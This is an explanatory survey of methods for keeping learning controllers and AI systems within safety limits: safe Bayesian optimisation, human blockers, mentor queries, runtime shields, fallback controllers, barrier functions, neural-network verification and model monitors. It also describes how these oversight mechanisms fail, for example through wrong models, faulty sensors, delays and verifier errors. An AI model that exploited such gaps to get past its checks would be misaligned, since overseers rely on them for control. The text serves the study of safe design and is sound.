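Suppose a plant wants to shorten the reactor's two-hour dosing time. The temperature that the mixture could reach if cooling failed must stay at least 10°C below the 110°C at which it decomposes. Engineers can estimate this margin to within 2°C, and they believe that dosing one minute faster reduces it by at most 1°C. If the plant always tests the shortest time that the rule allows, it might get these results:

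| Dosing time tested | Measured margin | Lower bound | Shortest time now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 30°C | 28°C | 102 minutes |
| 102 minutes | 24°C | 22°C | 90 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 17°C | 15°C | 85 minutes |
| 85 minutes | 13°C | 11°C | 84 minutes |

The steps shrink as the margin approaches the limit. The original SafeOpt maximises the same quantity that it keeps above the limit, but later versions, such as the one in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), can handle separate safety limits like this one.

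If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt will, with high probability, never test an unsafe setting and will eventually find a setting nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. It can't cross unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. If it started with dosing times above 75 minutes, and 75 minutes were unsafe but 60 were safe, it would never discover the 60-minute option.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cords of injured rats. It very rarely chose an unsafe setting, while a standard algorithm soon did. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a simpler version of SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller without any failures. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines SafeOpt's bounds with a return condition,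 so the agent enters a new state only if the state appears safe and the agent can get back from it.

### Tuning a particle accelerator

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has a proton accelerator with a beam of about 1.3 megawatts. Protons that stray from the beam can damage the machine, so operators adjust its magnets to reduce these losses. If a loss monitor's reading exceeds its limit, a protection system stops the beam.

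In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used algorithms related to SafeOpt to do this tuning. They began with five magnets, at about a twentieth of the normal beam current. Two algorithms that ignored the safety limits triggered the protection system, at steps 12 and 19, but none of the safe versions did.

At full current, the algorithms adjusted 16 magnets subject to 224 limits. The main safe version completed two runs without stopping the beam, and reduced losses at least as well as the human operators. Another safe version stopped the beam after 110 steps, which ended its run. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty estimates were wrong or that a noisy reading was close to its limit. They had set no safety margin in these runs and had combined all 224 limits into one, which may have made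 the relationship less smooth. They recommend more cautious settings, such as the 10% margin they used in the low-current tests.

This is good evidence that the approach works on a large and expensive machine. But because of the protection system, a wrong prediction wasted time instead of wrecking the accelerator. The experiment is weaker evidence that the approach would work in plants that have no such backup.

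### When small changes have large effects

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on numbers that engineers may not know. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced the theoretically justified β with a rule of thumb, usually 2. The substitution voids the guarantee, and in their simulations it could cause significant errors in the bounds.

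Calculating a valid β requires an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a number that describes how large and irregular the function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. If the assumed limit is too low, the algorithm can test unsafe settings. If it is much too high, the algorithm may stop exploring, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

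The safety of Fiedler and colleagues' alternative depends only on L and a bound on the measurement noise, which engineers can more often supply. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring on the high side, and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability.

Both alternatives still assume some kind of smoothness, which can fail at a threshold. In the dosing example, suppose the stirrer can't keep up when dosing takes less than 85 minutes, so the margin suddenly drops by 30°C. The rule allows a test at 84 minutes, where the margin would be about −17°C instead of the expected 12°C or more. The mixture could then reach 127°C, but only if cooling failed during that batch. The plant would probably survive the test, because the test measures how close the plant is to an accident and doesn't require one to happen.

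The choice of measurement matters even more when harm is delayed. A thermometer would read 60°C in every test, so an algorithm that relied on it would approve shorter and shorter dosing times. If the harm were corrosion that took three years to detect, the four tests in the table would take twelve years, unless the plant had a reliable early sign of corrosion.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

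People can also protect an agent while it learns. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play three Atari games and block any action that would cause a predefined catastrophe. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes with oversight, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without it. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The blocker failed there in unusual situations that the agent found as it played.

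Penalties without blocking didn't work as well. In Pong, an agent that lost points for each catastrophe kept causing them at a low rate, because it gradually forgot how bad they were and had to relearn it. This is a strong reason to keep the blocker in place after training.

Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. They note that a player about to lose a point in Pong often made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. Delayed physical harm likewise results from mistakes made well before it appears. The method also requires a person who can react in time, and the researchers estimated that some other Atari games would need years of human supervision.

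### Asking a mentor

If the agent could recognise unfamiliar situations, it could ask for help only when it needed to. Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied when this is possible. In each round, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's *regret* is

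mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance.

The agent must also be able to apply advice from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar situation, its payoff differs from that of the right action by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, they proved that in the worst case an agent must keep asking in a substantial share of rounds or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, a line could be divided into 10,000 sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help in the others. Over a million rounds at random points on the line, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. If L is 1 and the line has length 1, each wrong guess adds an average risk of one in 40,000.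 The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

The result is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with queries approach zero.

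Regret may fall very slowly. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, its upper limit shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving that limit takes eight times as many rounds with one feature and about two million times as many with ten.

### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 result, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues covers agents that must also earn rewards, in an environment where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

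This requires a stricter definition of regret. Some earlier work compared the agent's choices with the best ones available in the states it had reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no regret, because no other action there would be better. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same start and compare their total rewards, so the agent's regret includes the reward it loses by entering Hell.

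The proof has three parts. The first shows that an ordinary learning algorithm, designed to receive the right answer in every round, still works when it receives only answers to randomly timed questions. The second adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which prevents catastrophe. The third shows that an algorithm that can avoid catastrophe across all environments of the kind considered must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. For example, if it adds at most 0.1% to the total risk over 10,000 steps, it loses at most about 10 of a possible 10,000 points.

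Over time, the average loss of reward per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero. This shows that an agent can in principle learn to act independently in a world with permanent mistakes, which no earlier result had established for environments with infinitely many states. The algorithm isn't yet practical. With ten features, if the constant factor hidden in the bound is one, the agent might still ask for help on 53% of the first million steps. The algorithm also needs to observe everything relevant and measure perfectly how similar two situations are.

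The second requirement is another form of the threshold problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where sizes of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they say, a good description of the spots would treat the two sizes as very different. That is true, but someone would have to know about the jump to write that description.

### When the mentor doesn't know either

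Because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, it doesn't have to wait for harm to appear, which is an advantage over SafeOpt when the harm takes ten years. But the mentor still needs some way of knowing what causes harm, and the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor would approve a mixture that slowly dissolves the reactor, the agent may learn to approve it too.

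However, the mentor doesn't always need to know the best action. The 2025 paper describes a result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes happens to take the best one. The proof assumes finitely many states and possible environments, which is unrealistic for a chemical plant.

An overseer can still identify one safe action more easily than the best one. For example, an overseer who can't predict what a new mixture will do can refuse to make it, or ask for a test on a few grams. This works only if the agent asks before it does something that can't be undone.

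## Runtime shields and fallback controllers

A *shield* checks each action an AI system proposes at runtime and replaces any that could lead to harm. Safety then no longer depends on the system recognising when to ask for help. The shield works the same way whether a neural network or a person proposes the actions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can therefore update the AI system without verifying the shield again.

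A shield must act before the point of no return. Engineers use the term *safe set* for the states from which some available control keeps a system within its limits indefinitely. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the car is going any faster than that when it is 25 metres from a wall, it is outside the safe set, although it hasn't hit anything yet.

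### Building a shield from a specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how a computer can construct a shield for a learning system from a specification and an abstract model. The model can leave out most of the physics but must allow for everything the surroundings might do. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. In the model, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out.

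The computer treats this as a game in which the controller sets the valve and an imaginary opponent picks the flows. It works backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the specification.
2. Mark every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if every possible response leaves the game in this region.

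The tank game has 602 states. The resulting shield won't open the valve above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would fill the tank to 100. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because if the valve closed at 3, the tank could run dry before the valve could reopen.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield blocks an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then break the specification. The shield can either give the AI system a list of allowed actions or correct the actions it chooses. Correcting actions also works on a system that has finished training. Like the blocker in the Atari games, the shield has to stay in place after training.

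The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If higher water pressure raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, so the shield allows every action from then on. This is logical because the guarantee covers only what the model allows, but a plant should instead switch to its most cautious setting as soon as its model proves wrong.

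### A trusted fallback

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the *Simplex* design in 1995. It needs only one safe course of action instead of a list for every state. An advanced controller runs the plant while a simple *fallback controller* stands by. A decision module must hand control to the fallback while the plant is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it within its limits from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls this a recoverable state.

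Engineers can try to work out the recoverable states in advance, but for complex systems they often find only a small part of them. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) says that the regions in the original design were usually very conservative and so restricted the advanced controller unnecessarily.

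The decision module can instead simulate what would happen if the plant took the proposed action and the fallback then took over. It allows the action if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the plant can hold indefinitely. For example, a car might stop, and a plane might circle. A forecast of a few seconds can therefore be enough to establish safety for as long as necessary.

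*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that, with checks like these, engineers don't have to verify the fallback in advance. The system stores the last path that passed the check and follows it if the fallback's next proposal fails it. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

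### Keeping fighter jets from hitting the ground

Real F-16s have a fallback too, with the pilot acting as the advanced controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps simulating a single manoeuvre, which is to roll upright and pull up at five times the force of gravity. If the simulated path would come within a safety margin of the terrain on a digital map, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

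In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the jet fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, saw the dive and three times ordered the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor, as overseer, detected the problem in time but could not control the jet, so the fallback had to act.

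Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by about 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

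These numbers come from organisations that developed the system, and a count of saves leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent. But in a case like the 2016 dive, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without it. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

Auto GCAS also had to win pilots' trust. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers gave preventing collisions a lower priority than doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system doesn't take over during landing or mid-air refuelling, and pilots can switch it off. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt uncomfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds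 to spare. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

Waiting until the last moment is reasonable here because engineers can predict an F-16's flight precisely and the ground doesn't move. Few chemical plant operators could predict their plant's point of no return to within 1.5 seconds.

### A dosing limit for the reactor

A *barrier function* allows gentler corrections than switching to a fallback controller. It is a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter adjusts each action just enough to keep the function from falling below zero.

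For the reactor described earlier, let T be the temperature in °C, Tj the temperature of the jacket, X the share of the charge that is in the vessel but hasn't reacted, and u the share that the pump adds per hour. If the reaction uses up a share r per hour, X changes at the rate

u − r.

Reacting the full charge would warm the mixture by 120°C, and the jacket cools it in proportion to the difference in temperature. T therefore changes at the rate

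120r − c(T − Tj),

where the constant c describes how well the jacket cools. The hard part to predict is r, which depends on impurities, mixing and temperature. But r cancels out of the sum T + 120X, which changes at the rate

120u − c(T − Tj).

This sum is the temperature that the mixture would reach if cooling failed now, so it must stay at or below 110°C. The barrier function is the remaining margin:

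h = 110 − (T + 120X).

Stopping the pump while h is at least zero will keep h from going negative, as long as the jacket is no warmer than the mixture. The temperature will then also stay at or below 110°C, because X can't be negative.

The filter lets h shrink by at most γh per hour, so h can approach zero but never cross it. This gives the dosing limit

120u ≤ c(T − Tj) + γh.

If the plan's dosing rate is within the limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the pump runs at the limit.

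Suppose limescale has weakened the jacket's cooling, so that c is only 0.6 per hour. The jacket is 20°C cooler than the mixture, h is 10°C and γ is 1 per hour. The right-hand side is 0.6 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 22, so the pump can add at most 22/120, or about 0.18, of the charge per hour, which is less than the plan's rate of 0.5.

The filter also works if the reaction never starts. There is then no heat to remove, so a jacket that holds the mixture at 60°C is at 60°C itself, and the cooling term is zero. The thermometer reads 60°C throughout, but the filter slows the pump from the beginning:

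| Minutes of dosing | Temperature in store, unfiltered plan | Filter's limit, share of charge per hour | Temperature in store, filtered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60°C | 0.42 | 60°C |
| 30 | 90°C | 0.25 | 80°C |
| 50 | 110°C | 0.18 | 88°C |
| 70 | 130°C | 0.13 | 94°C |
| 120 | 180°C | 0.06 | 103°C |

Nobody has to notice that the reaction has stalled or predict when it will start. An overseer who can't predict the reaction's speed can therefore still bound the process, even if the AI system is much better at predicting it.

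The protection makes charging slower. If the weakened jacket removed a steady 12°C per hour, a full charge would take nearly six hours instead of two. No other controller could safely go much faster, because the reaction releases enough heat to raise the temperature by 120°C and the starting margin is only 50°C, so the jacket has to remove the rest.

With γ at 5 per hour, the limit in the first example would be 0.52, so the filter would allow the plan's rate. It would then have to cut the rate more sharply later, which a slow pump might not be able to do. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes barrier functions for automated laboratories, recommends choosing γ to suit the equipment.

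The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of X. If the true value is five percentage points higher than the estimate, the real margin is 6°C smaller than it appears. A heat balance can supply X, but the calculation uses c, so if nobody has noticed the limescale, it will overestimate the heat the jacket has removed and therefore underestimate X. A probe that measures X directly avoids this error but could miss unmixed reagent elsewhere in the vessel, like the reagent at Griesheim. The safest course is to use the highest plausible value of X.

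The 110°C threshold must also be right. If an impurity makes the mixture decompose at 95°C, the filter will allow it to get that hot.

### Acting on late information

A reading of X may arrive late. If the sample is 15 minutes old and the pump has been adding half the charge per hour, another 12.5% of the charge has gone in since the sample was taken. That is enough to raise the temperature by 15°C, or 12°C after the weakened jacket's cooling, so a 10°C margin calculated from the sample has already been used up. The filter can correct for the delay because the pump records how much it has added.

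When observations are delayed, a controller has a record of its own recent actions but not of what a pedestrian has just done. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield for this kind of uncertainty. From the last known state and the actions taken since, the shield computes every state that could have resulted, and it allows a new action only if it is safe in all of them. In the paper's driving simulation, a pedestrian could move one metre in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian might be anywhere within about three metres of the last observed position, so the shield made the car brake earlier.

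In a simpler test, a robot collected treasure on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. These are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps:

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Times the shield intervened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A delay of three steps cost the robot more than a third of its treasure.

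Delay also makes shields harder to compute. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that a game with delayed observations is equivalent to an ordinary game with exponentially many states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues save time by first solving the game for short delays and discarding states where no shield could guarantee safety. Even so, computing the shield for two cars at a crossing took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. Each extra step, or half-second of delay, multiplied the time by about 3.5. If that growth continued, computing the shield for a ten-second delay would take more than 9,000 years.

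For harm that takes years to appear, the overseer needs a much simpler model. Suppose inspectors measure the reactor's 5 mm steel wall once a year, and chemists know only that each batch dissolves at most 0.01 mm. At 1,000 batches a year, up to 10 mm could dissolve between inspections. A shield that guaranteed at least 3 mm of steel would stop production after 200 batches, even if each batch actually dissolved only 0.002 mm. More frequent measurement helps production as well as safety, because with monthly inspections the plant could keep running until the measured loss came close to the 2 mm limit.

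### Forecasting over long periods

Uncertainty about the future also grows, and a shield can allow for it by computing the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system might be in at a given time. If a vehicle's acceleration might differ from the forecast by 0.1 metres per second squared, its position is uncertain by 5 metres after ten seconds and by 500 metres after 100. Exact reachable sets are usually hard to calculate, so computers use simpler shapes, such as boxes, that are sure to contain them. These shapes also include states the system can't reach, which makes the shield even more cautious.

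Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between the length of the forecast and the size of the set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely. The fallback can reach a larger set sooner, so the forecast can be shorter. A plant that can shut down safely within a minute needs only a one-minute forecast of its fallback, while one that takes a day to cool needs a day-long forecast. An overseer who can't improve the forecasts may still be able to demand a faster shutdown.

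### When no action is completely safe

Some hazards have no worst case that a shield could guard against. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a car following another whose speed varies at random. If the variations follow a bell curve, very large ones are unlikely but possible, so no following distance is completely safe, and a shield that required certainty of safety would reject every action.

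Probabilistic shields instead limit the chance of harm. In Zhong and colleagues' *Safe-visor* design, a safety advisor calculates the action most likely to meet the specification. A supervisor checks each action from the AI system against the same specification and uses the advisor's action instead if the system's action is too dangerous.

The supervisor considers the history of the run because small risks add up over many actions. To keep the total risk of a batch of 100 decisions below 1%, each decision can carry a risk of only about 0.01%.

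To calculate these probabilities, the computer replaces the continuous system with a finite number of states. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model, so Zhong and colleagues let engineers use a simplified model of a large plant. Their guarantee accounts for the errors from both approximations. The guarantee in an earlier version of the design ignored the error from dividing up the states, and the researchers could check it only by experiment. But the probabilities depend on a correct description of the noise. If large disturbances are more common than the bell curve implies, the true risk is higher than the guarantee suggests.

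### Hazards that a shield misses

A shield protects only against the harms in its specification. The reactor's dosing limit controls only heat, so it would allow a recipe that released poisonous gas at 60°C. An AI system that searches for higher yields may be more likely to propose such a recipe once the shield has blocked the hotter ones.

Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. One design deals with the more urgent danger first, even if that means entering the forbidden airspace. A plant with separate shields for temperature, pressure and emissions needs someone to decide in advance which takes priority.

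A shield with faulty sensors can cause an accident. If an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its inputs and doesn't take over if a system it relies on has failed. That makes sense when a pilot is flying, but there might be nobody ready to take control of a reactor if its shield switched itself off, so the plant should stop dosing instead.

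*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that a second copy of a learned component can share the first one's faults. The shield's own computer can also fail. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so the plant is unprotected if an operating system crash stops the fallback controller or the decision module.

A shield also misses harm that occurs beyond its horizon. If it checks each two-hour batch separately, it would allow the acidic recipe that slowly dissolves the reactor wall, because no single batch breaks a limit. Engineers can fix this by having the shield track estimated wall thickness across batches, but only if someone has anticipated corrosion.

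## Proving that a controller stays within limits

A shield checks actions one at a time while the plant runs. People can instead prove beforehand that some controllers will always stay within their limits. Such a proof needs a world model, a specification, and a certificate showing that the controller meets the specification in that model.

Suppose a controller holds a robot's tool near a target. The tool is x centimetres to the right of the target and y centimetres above it. According to the model, x changes at the rate −x + y and y at the rate −x − y. The tool starts within 1 cm of the target and must never be more than 2 cm away. Simulations can test thousands of starting points, but not all of them. The barrier function h = 4 − (x² + y²) covers every one, and an overseer can check it in three steps:

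1. At every permitted start, x² + y² is at most 1, so h is at least 3.
2. At every forbidden position, x² + y² is more than 4, so h is negative.
3. By algebra, h changes at the rate 2(x² + y²). Where h is zero, this equals 8, so h is rising and can't fall below zero.

The tool therefore stays within 2 cm forever, if the model is right. For a plant with dozens of variables, finding a suitable h might require a system far more capable than its overseer. The overseer would still check h by testing the same three conditions, and an incorrect h would fail no matter who proposed it. The overseer doesn't have to trust the system or understand how it found h.

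With a neural network in the loop, the third condition is too complicated to check by hand. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used a computer both to find a suitable function and to check it. Their network steered a simulated car along a straight path at constant speed. They ran simulations from random starts and fitted a candidate function to the results. A solver then searched for any state that broke the conditions. If it found one, they simulated from that state, refitted the function and tried again, until the solver established that no such state existed. The method worked for networks with up to a thousand neurons, but the model had only two variables, the car's distance from the path and its angle to the path.

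### Neural networks that avoid collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as turning left or continuing as before. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks with a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. One property is that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network never indicates that the way is clear.

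Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every neuron is therefore either on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them one by one, so a verifier has to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

Most leading verifiers prove that a controller stays within limits by calculating rough bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The sum must never exceed 1.5. Each neuron's output is at most 1, so the rough bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, so the sum is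 again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove that the sum stays within the limit for every input in the range.

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test. Verifying them originally took from seconds to days per property, and some attempts never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The properties held in 139 cases, and the tools found inputs that violated them in the other 47. An overseer relying on ordinary testing might have missed some of those inputs.

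### What verifiers can handle

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. These are some of its results:

| Test | Parameters in each network | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
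| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The image classifier is about 10,000 times larger than a collision-avoidance network, but verifiers check it only for slight changes to particular photographs. A safety certificate has to hold in every state the controller might encounter. The controllers in that test have only two to six state variables. If a plant has 50, splitting the range of each variable once produces 2⁵⁰ pieces, about a million billion. Verifiers can often avoid examining most of the pieces, but the competition doesn't show that they could do so for a whole chemical plant.

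Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place, counting answers that lacked a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, 77 more than the winner settled. ACT may be better at this task, or some of its answers may be wrong. When a tool falsely reports that a property holds, the competition penalises it only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of this test had already removed the cases with easily found counterexamples.

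A checkable proof would confirm a verifier's result. Suppose a verifier reports that no input can satisfy x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 4. Its proof, called a certificate, can be an instruction to add the first two conditions, which gives x + y ≥ 5 and contradicts the third. With thousands of conditions, finding the right combination is hard, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a checker for certificates of this kind produced by Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and proved the checker correct. The competition's organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

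This matters more as AI systems begin to write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 cases with no recorded errors, but an overseer who can't inspect its code would have a much better reason to trust it if it also produced certificates that a small, independent program could check.

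Even a correct proof may not describe the software that actually runs. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that existing techniques therefore can't rule out faults in the actual program, and provides 912 test cases for tools that attempt this. General-purpose proof assistants could in principle connect all the pieces, but Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network's definition into one may crash it.

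### From a network to a moving machine

A network can satisfy every property on a list and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each instruction changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. A separate annual competition is for tools that check controllers together with the machines they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which had 12 test problems and four participating tools. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car travelling at about 30 metres per second when the car in front suddenly brakes. The tools have to show that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres in total at the starting speed. Another problem uses nine small networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend,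 and coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft counts as a failure.

Proving that a controller stays within limits for all time usually takes more human insight. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University, handles *hybrid systems*, which combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous physical motion. A small core program checks every proof step, so the methods that search for proofs can be as complex as needed.

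A standard exercise is a car that must stop before an obstacle. Its controller makes a decision at least every ε seconds. The car can accelerate at up to A and is sure to brake at b or more. If its speed is v, it may accelerate only if

vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b ≤ distance to the obstacle.

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next decision, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. If the condition fails, the car must brake. At 20 metres per second, with ε = 0.1 seconds, A = 2 and b = 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 2.0 + 25.5 = 27.5 metres. A person can use KeYmaera X to prove that a car that starts with room to stop and follows this rule never hits the obstacle, for any values of A, b and ε. The proof doesn't depend on what chooses the acceleration, so a neural network of any size could choose it, as long as something enforces the rule.

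In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues applied the approach to ACAS X, the version of the collision-avoidance system for large aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. Using an earlier version of the prover, they worked out when each instruction is safe, and found cases in which the system's instructions conflicted with their results. In 2024, Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer connected such proofs to neural-network verifiers. They proved which actions are safe, then verified that a network chooses only those. For a set of vertical collision-avoidance networks, they proved safety for unlimited time in two scenarios and mapped out the failures in others.

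### Checking that the model still fits

The proof about the car assumes that it can always brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is false on ice. Mitsch and Platzer created ModelPlex in 2014 to detect such mismatches. It turns the model from a KeYmaera X proof into a monitor that compares successive sensor readings, and proves that the monitor is correct. As long as the model allows every observed change, the safety proof applies to the real run. If the model doesn't allow a change, the monitor switches control to a fallback.

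Suppose the car brakes from 20 metres per second when it is 25 metres from a wall. After 0.1 seconds, the model allows a speed of at most 19.2 metres per second. If the road is icy and the car slows at only 3 metres per second squared, its measured speed is 19.7, and the monitor reports the mismatch at once. But the car needs 67 metres to stop on ice, so it hits the wall at about 16 metres per second. If it had briefly tested its brakes 70 metres away, the same monitor would have given the warning in time for it to stop.

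Overseers of irreversible plans should therefore test a model's critical assumptions while they can still act on the results. For slow harm, this may require a measurement made for that purpose. For example, a monitor that compares only temperatures and pressures with the predictions of a model that ignores corrosion will detect no discrepancy until the vessel leaks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems in general. It defines a *guaranteed safe* system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Where neither is possible, it may be an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable as computing time increases. The world model should cover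 every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of including too many possibilities. Ideally, the public would decide through collective deliberation how much risk the specification allows.

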